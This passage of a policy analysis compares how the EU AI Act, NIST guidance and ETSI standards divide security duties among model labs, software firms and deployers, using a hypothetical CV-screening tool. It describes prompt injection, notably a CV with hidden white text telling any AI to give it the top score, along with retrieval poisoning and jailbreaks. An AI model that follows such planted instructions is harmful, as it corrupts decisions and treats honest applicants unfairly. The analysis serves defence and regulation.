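The list uses terms from older machine-learning research, such as "adversarial examples" and "model evasion". It does not mention prompt injection, though a planted instruction is probably an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Retrieval poisoning fits the list less clearly. A false document in a retrieval store is not training data under the Act's definition, because it is not used to fit the model's parameters, and a model that accurately repeats the document has arguably made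 no mistake. The general duty of resilience should still cover the attack, since an outsider has altered the system's outputs.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* contains the rule for models, but only for those with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model adversarially in order to identify and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

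This last duty differs from Article 15 in what it protects. Another recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests meeting it by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". A company could prevent the theft of its weights and satisfy this duty even if its model followed every instruction that a stranger planted in a document.

| | Article 15 | Article 55, cybersecurity duty |
|---|---|---|
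| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who must comply | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Main danger | An outsider changes what the system does | Someone steals, leaks or tampers with the model |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has the same focus. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their models from theft and from unauthorised access or release, and to stating which kinds of attacker they are defending against. The commitment does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from such a model, but it would not make sense for planted instructions.

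The Code covers jailbreaks under a different commitment on safety measures, which should withstand attempts to defeat them. AI companies make a similar distinction when they send jailbreak reports to safety teams instead of their security bug bounties. Following the Code is voluntary. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company that follows one is not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

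### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. The European Parliament and Council explain that they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

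The start date of the rules for models did not change. In December 2026, a company that supplies a powerful model will therefore already have security duties under the Act, while a company that uses the model to screen job applicants will have none under Article 15 for another year. Other laws apply in the meantime, including the EU's data protection rules on keeping personal data secure.

Some hiring tools may be exempt from Article 15 for longer. If a company puts a tool on the market before December 2027, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. (Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The amendments do not specify whether a new model counts as a change in design. When a developer retires a model and directs its customers to a new one, the model behind a tool may be replaced without the tool's provider editing any code.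 Attack success rates against the agent program OpenClaw varied almost threefold with the choice of model, so a replacement can make a tool much safer or much easier to attack. A regulator would therefore have good reason to treat a new model as a significant change.

### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose a small software firm builds a tool that scores CVs with a model it rents from an AI lab through an API. A hotel chain buys the tool. One applicant adds a line to their CV, in white text on a white background, instructing any AI to give the CV the highest score. The tool gives it that score, and a better applicant loses the interview. Suppose also that this happens in 2028 and that the tool went on sale after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools took effect.

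The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the lab to give firms that build on its model enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Act's minimum list for this documentation covers matters such as input formats, licences and acceptable uses. It does not mention the results of attacks, though it would be useful to report how often the model follows instructions planted in files. The lab must record its evaluation results in a separate technical file that authorities, but not customers, can request.

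If the model has systemic risk, the lab must also test it adversarially, but only to find systemic risks. One unfair interview list is far below that level. A systemic risk must also be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models follow planted instructions too, so the flaw seems not to qualify even if it spreads at scale through thousands of hiring tools.

The software firm has the heaviest duties, because it is the provider of a high-risk system. Besides meeting Article 15, it must assess the tool's conformity with the Act, register it, and correct it if it falls short, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. The firm cannot retrain the model, but it can add defences in the application. It could give the model only text that is visible on the page, which would lower r in the formula p = r × f × e for this attack. It could also use ordinary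 code to reject a high score unless the qualifications behind it appear in that visible text, which would lower e.

The AI Act now also treats the tool as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, and meets that law's conditions. According to the European Parliament and Council, this applies only to the extent that the firm's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, so the firm must still address planted instructions.

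The hotel chain is a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. It must follow the firm's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", according to the law as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that the chain must monitor the tool, and suspend it and inform others if it becomes a risk. The chain must also tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. If it used the tool on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it would have to inform them and their representatives beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

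Human oversight may not help much here, because a recruiter who opens the CV sees an ordinary page with a high score and has no reason to look for white text. Oversight could catch the trick if the tool displayed the exact text that the model received, or flagged differences between that text and the visible page, but only the software firm can add such a feature.

### Where a gap remains

None of these duties requires the lab to make its model better at resisting planted instructions. The 2026 amendments partly address this through Article 25, which divides responsibility along the supply chain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* shows both the old and new wording. The provider of a high-risk system already needed a written agreement with anyone who supplied "tools, services, components, or processes" for it, and the new version adds "AI model" to the list. The old wording probably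 covered models already, since Recital 97 calls them "essential components of AI systems", but the new wording makes this explicit.

The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help that the software firm needs to comply with the Act. According to the amended text in EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, breaking this rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two companies still have to negotiate the details, and a small firm may have little choice but to accept the lab's standard terms. The EU's AI Office may publish recommended contract terms, although the paragraph that allows this still lists only tools, services, components and processes.

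Suppose the hotel chain had told a general-purpose chat assistant to rank CVs instead of buying the tool. Under another part of Article 25, giving the assistant this high-risk purpose could make the chain itself the provider of a high-risk system, with all of the software firm's duties. The assistant's original provider would then have to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give the chain access for testing. The original provider could avoid these obligations if it had already "clearly specified", in a single sentence in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

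The software firm cannot use this rule, because the lab supplied it with a model and the rule covers only systems. The firm has to rely on its contract and on the more general documentation under Article 53, while a hotel chain that types its instructions into a chat window built on the same weights may have a legal right to a list of failure modes. This difference is hard to justify, since the firm's tool may screen applicants for hundreds of employers.

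Article 53 exempts the developer of a free, open-source model from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk. Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models" from the written agreement. If the software firm downloads an open-source model without systemic risk, it therefore seems to need an agreement with a developer that owes it no documentation and may not know the firm exists. The model's licence might count as the agreement, but standard licences seldom promise technical help.

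The firm might also fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners as a separate group from foundation model providers, integrators and deployers, but the Act has no such category. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company does not automatically take on a model provider's duties by modifying a model. The Commission's guidance suggests a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning would not reach. The last company to change the weights will therefore usually have no duties as a model provider, though Article 15 would still require the software firm to protect its fine-tuning data against poisoning.

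Enforcement is also split. The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole authority over general-purpose models, while a national authority would supervise the firm's tool and the hotel chain's use of it. The national authority could order the firm to fix a tool that was too easy to fool, but could not order the lab to retrain its model. If the lab had built the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this arrangement to models and systems from different companies in the same group to make supervision more coherent.

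There is a good case for placing the main duty on the software firm, which knows that the text comes from strangers who want a high score and can change what the model reads and what happens to the answer. The lab does not know which of its customers process CVs, and no lab can yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. But the firm needs to know how often the model fails in order to decide how strict the other checks should be. The EU could help by adding the results of injection tests to the minimum documentation for customers. The lab would not have to reach any particular score, and the firm could compare models before building on one.

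### NIST's three kinds of organisation

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Of its documents, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, separates the parties most clearly. It adds advice about AI to NIST's general framework for writing secure software, and is written for organisations that produce AI models, those that build AI systems on these models, and those that acquire the systems. In the recruitment example, these are the lab, the software firm and the hotel chain.

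This division is close to the EU's, but it has no legal consequences and does not depend on whether a use is high-risk. A firm that builds a tool for summarising recipes is a system producer, and so is one that builds a tool for screening job applicants. Buyers can also use the guidance to ask for evidence. The hotel chain, for example, could ask the software firm which practices it follows and which it leaves to the lab.

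The document defines its scope less clearly. It covers "AI model development", which includes training and evaluating models but also "incorporating and integrating AI models into other software", according to the definition reproduced in the Printer Working Group's presentation *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). By that definition, the software firm is doing model development when it connects its CV tool to the lab's API, even though it never handles the model's weights.

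The wording probably reflects the document's origin. NIST wrote it in response to a 2023 presidential order that asked for secure development practices for generative AI and for powerful "foundation models". (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the guidance remains available.) Because the guidance extends a framework for software developers, it covers all kinds of development but not the deployment or operation of AI systems, so the hotel chain's daily use of the tool is mostly outside its scope.

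A reader can usually tell from the task who should carry it out. The lab, or a firm that fine-tunes the model, should check the integrity of training data before use. Whoever stores the weights should protect them from theft. The advice to log and validate a model's inputs and outputs, and to clean or discard those that cause problems, mainly concerns the software firm, which decides what goes into the prompt and what its code does with the answer.

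### Attacks on models and risks of "generative AI"

Many of the entries in AI 100-2, NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describe attacks on models themselves, such as training-data poisoning. The 2025 edition also covers indirect prompt injection, which works only if some software brings the attacker's text to the model, so in these passages "model" means a model inside a deployed application.

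AI 100-2 warns application designers that existing defences are incomplete and suggests they assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed wherever a model reads untrusted text. They could then divide the work among several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted data only through a narrow interface. CaMeL, which uses separate models for planning and reading, is one such design. The catalogue explains well how attacks work, but its headings do not show who should repair the flaw. An analyst who uses it to count "attacks on machine learning" would include EchoLeak, even though Microsoft repaired it in the Copilot application.

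AI 600-1, NIST's July 2024 profile of generative AI, lists 12 risks, only one of which is information security. Others include false answers, privacy and environmental damage. The profile takes its definition of generative AI from the 2023 presidential order, which called it a "class of AI models", but many of the profile's recommended actions are for generative AI *systems*. It also notes that risks can arise at "individual model or system levels", at the level of an application, or across a whole ecosystem.

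That phrase combines the two things that the EU keeps separate. The profile also uses "application" to mean a particular use of AI, such as screening CVs, and not the software around a model. A compliance officer who works with both texts could easily put the CV tool at the wrong level. The broad wording does little harm when a company first lists its risks, because a false answer or a privacy leak needs attention whichever part caused it, but it becomes a problem when the company assigns the repairs.

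The profile is more precise about prompt injection, and describes indirect prompt injection as an attack on applications that incorporate an LLM. That description would help the software firm recognise the risk in its CV tool.

### NIST's cybersecurity profile and control overlays

In December 2025, NIST also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns flaws in a company's own AI. The guidance on the other two could also help a company that owns no AI product, such as a hotel chain that receives AI-written phishing emails.

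The control overlays are more specific. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security controls, such as rules for granting access and keeping logs, and an overlay adapts them to a particular situation. A concept paper from August 2025 proposed five overlays for AI. One is for AI developers, and the other four are for organisations that use generative AI assistants, use or fine-tune predictive AI, run a single agent, or run several agents together.

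Sorting guidance by use avoids much of the trouble with the terms "model" and "system". The same weights can power an assistant that drafts letters and an agent that sends them, and these need different controls. A separate overlay for systems with several agents is also well justified, because planted text has passed from one CaMeL-protected agent to another and become a trusted instruction on the way. The developer overlay, however, would need to distinguish a lab from a software firm, since only the lab can change how the model is trained.

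### ETSI's standard for "AI Models and Systems"

In April 2025, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification of baseline security requirements for "AI Models and Systems". It based the specification on a voluntary code of practice from the British government. The successor, EN 304 223, is a full European Standard, a status that requires approval by national standards bodies. Both documents contain 13 principles, which cover a product's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

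ETSI assigns most provisions to named groups. Developers create or adapt a model or a system. System operators deploy one within their own infrastructure. Data custodians control the data that it uses. There are also end-users, and "affected entities", such as the job applicants whose CVs the tool scores. The companies in the recruitment example have different titles under each text:

| Company | EU AI Act | NIST SP 800-218A | ETSI |
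|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Provider of a general-purpose model | Producer of an AI model | Developer |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Producer of an AI system | Developer |
| Hotel chain | Deployer | Acquirer of an AI system | System operator if it runs the tool itself; its recruiters are end-users |

Of the three, only ETSI gives the lab and the software firm the same title, "developer", so some of its provisions for developers can apply to only one of them. For example, developers should document where they obtained public training data, but a firm that rents a finished model has no such data and cannot find out where the lab's came from. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of checksum, for the model components they share. This protects people who download weights, but not the software firm, which receives only answers from the lab's servers.

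Other provisions concern only the application. Developers and system operators must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. The lab cannot do this, because it does not know which mailboxes or databases its customers will connect. Whoever operates the application must also log what the system and its users do.

Some provisions do not clearly separate the model from the system. One calls for developers to keep a record of changes to system prompts and other "model configuration", although changing a system prompt does not change the model's weights. Another directs developers to treat a major system update as though they had developed a new version of the model, and to repeat their security tests. This is wrong if taken literally, since a firm that connects its CV tool to a mailbox has not changed the model, but it is excellent practical advice because the new connection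 can turn a harmless mistake by the model into a leak.

The British code explains that it uses "AI systems" throughout for consistency, and that its wording is broad partly because it is meant to cover many kinds of AI and organisation. A single document covering both models and applications also suits a company such as Google, which trains models and sells applications built on them, and it describes in one place the attacks that depend on both. OWASP's mixed list has the same advantage.

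The drawback appears when a customer asks for proof. If the lab states that it meets EN 304 223, the hotel chain might assume that the statement also covers the CV tool. The lab may have tested its model thoroughly and met every provision it could, but nobody may have checked whether the tool passes hidden text to the model. The chain would need a separate statement from the software firm, listing the provisions the firm meets itself, those it relies on the lab to meet, and those that do not apply.

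Meeting the ETSI standard would not by itself prove compliance with Article 15 either. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards meant to give companies a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The software firm can still use ETSI's provisions as a checklist while it prepares for December 2027, especially those on permissions, logging and repeated testing, which it can carry out without the lab's help.
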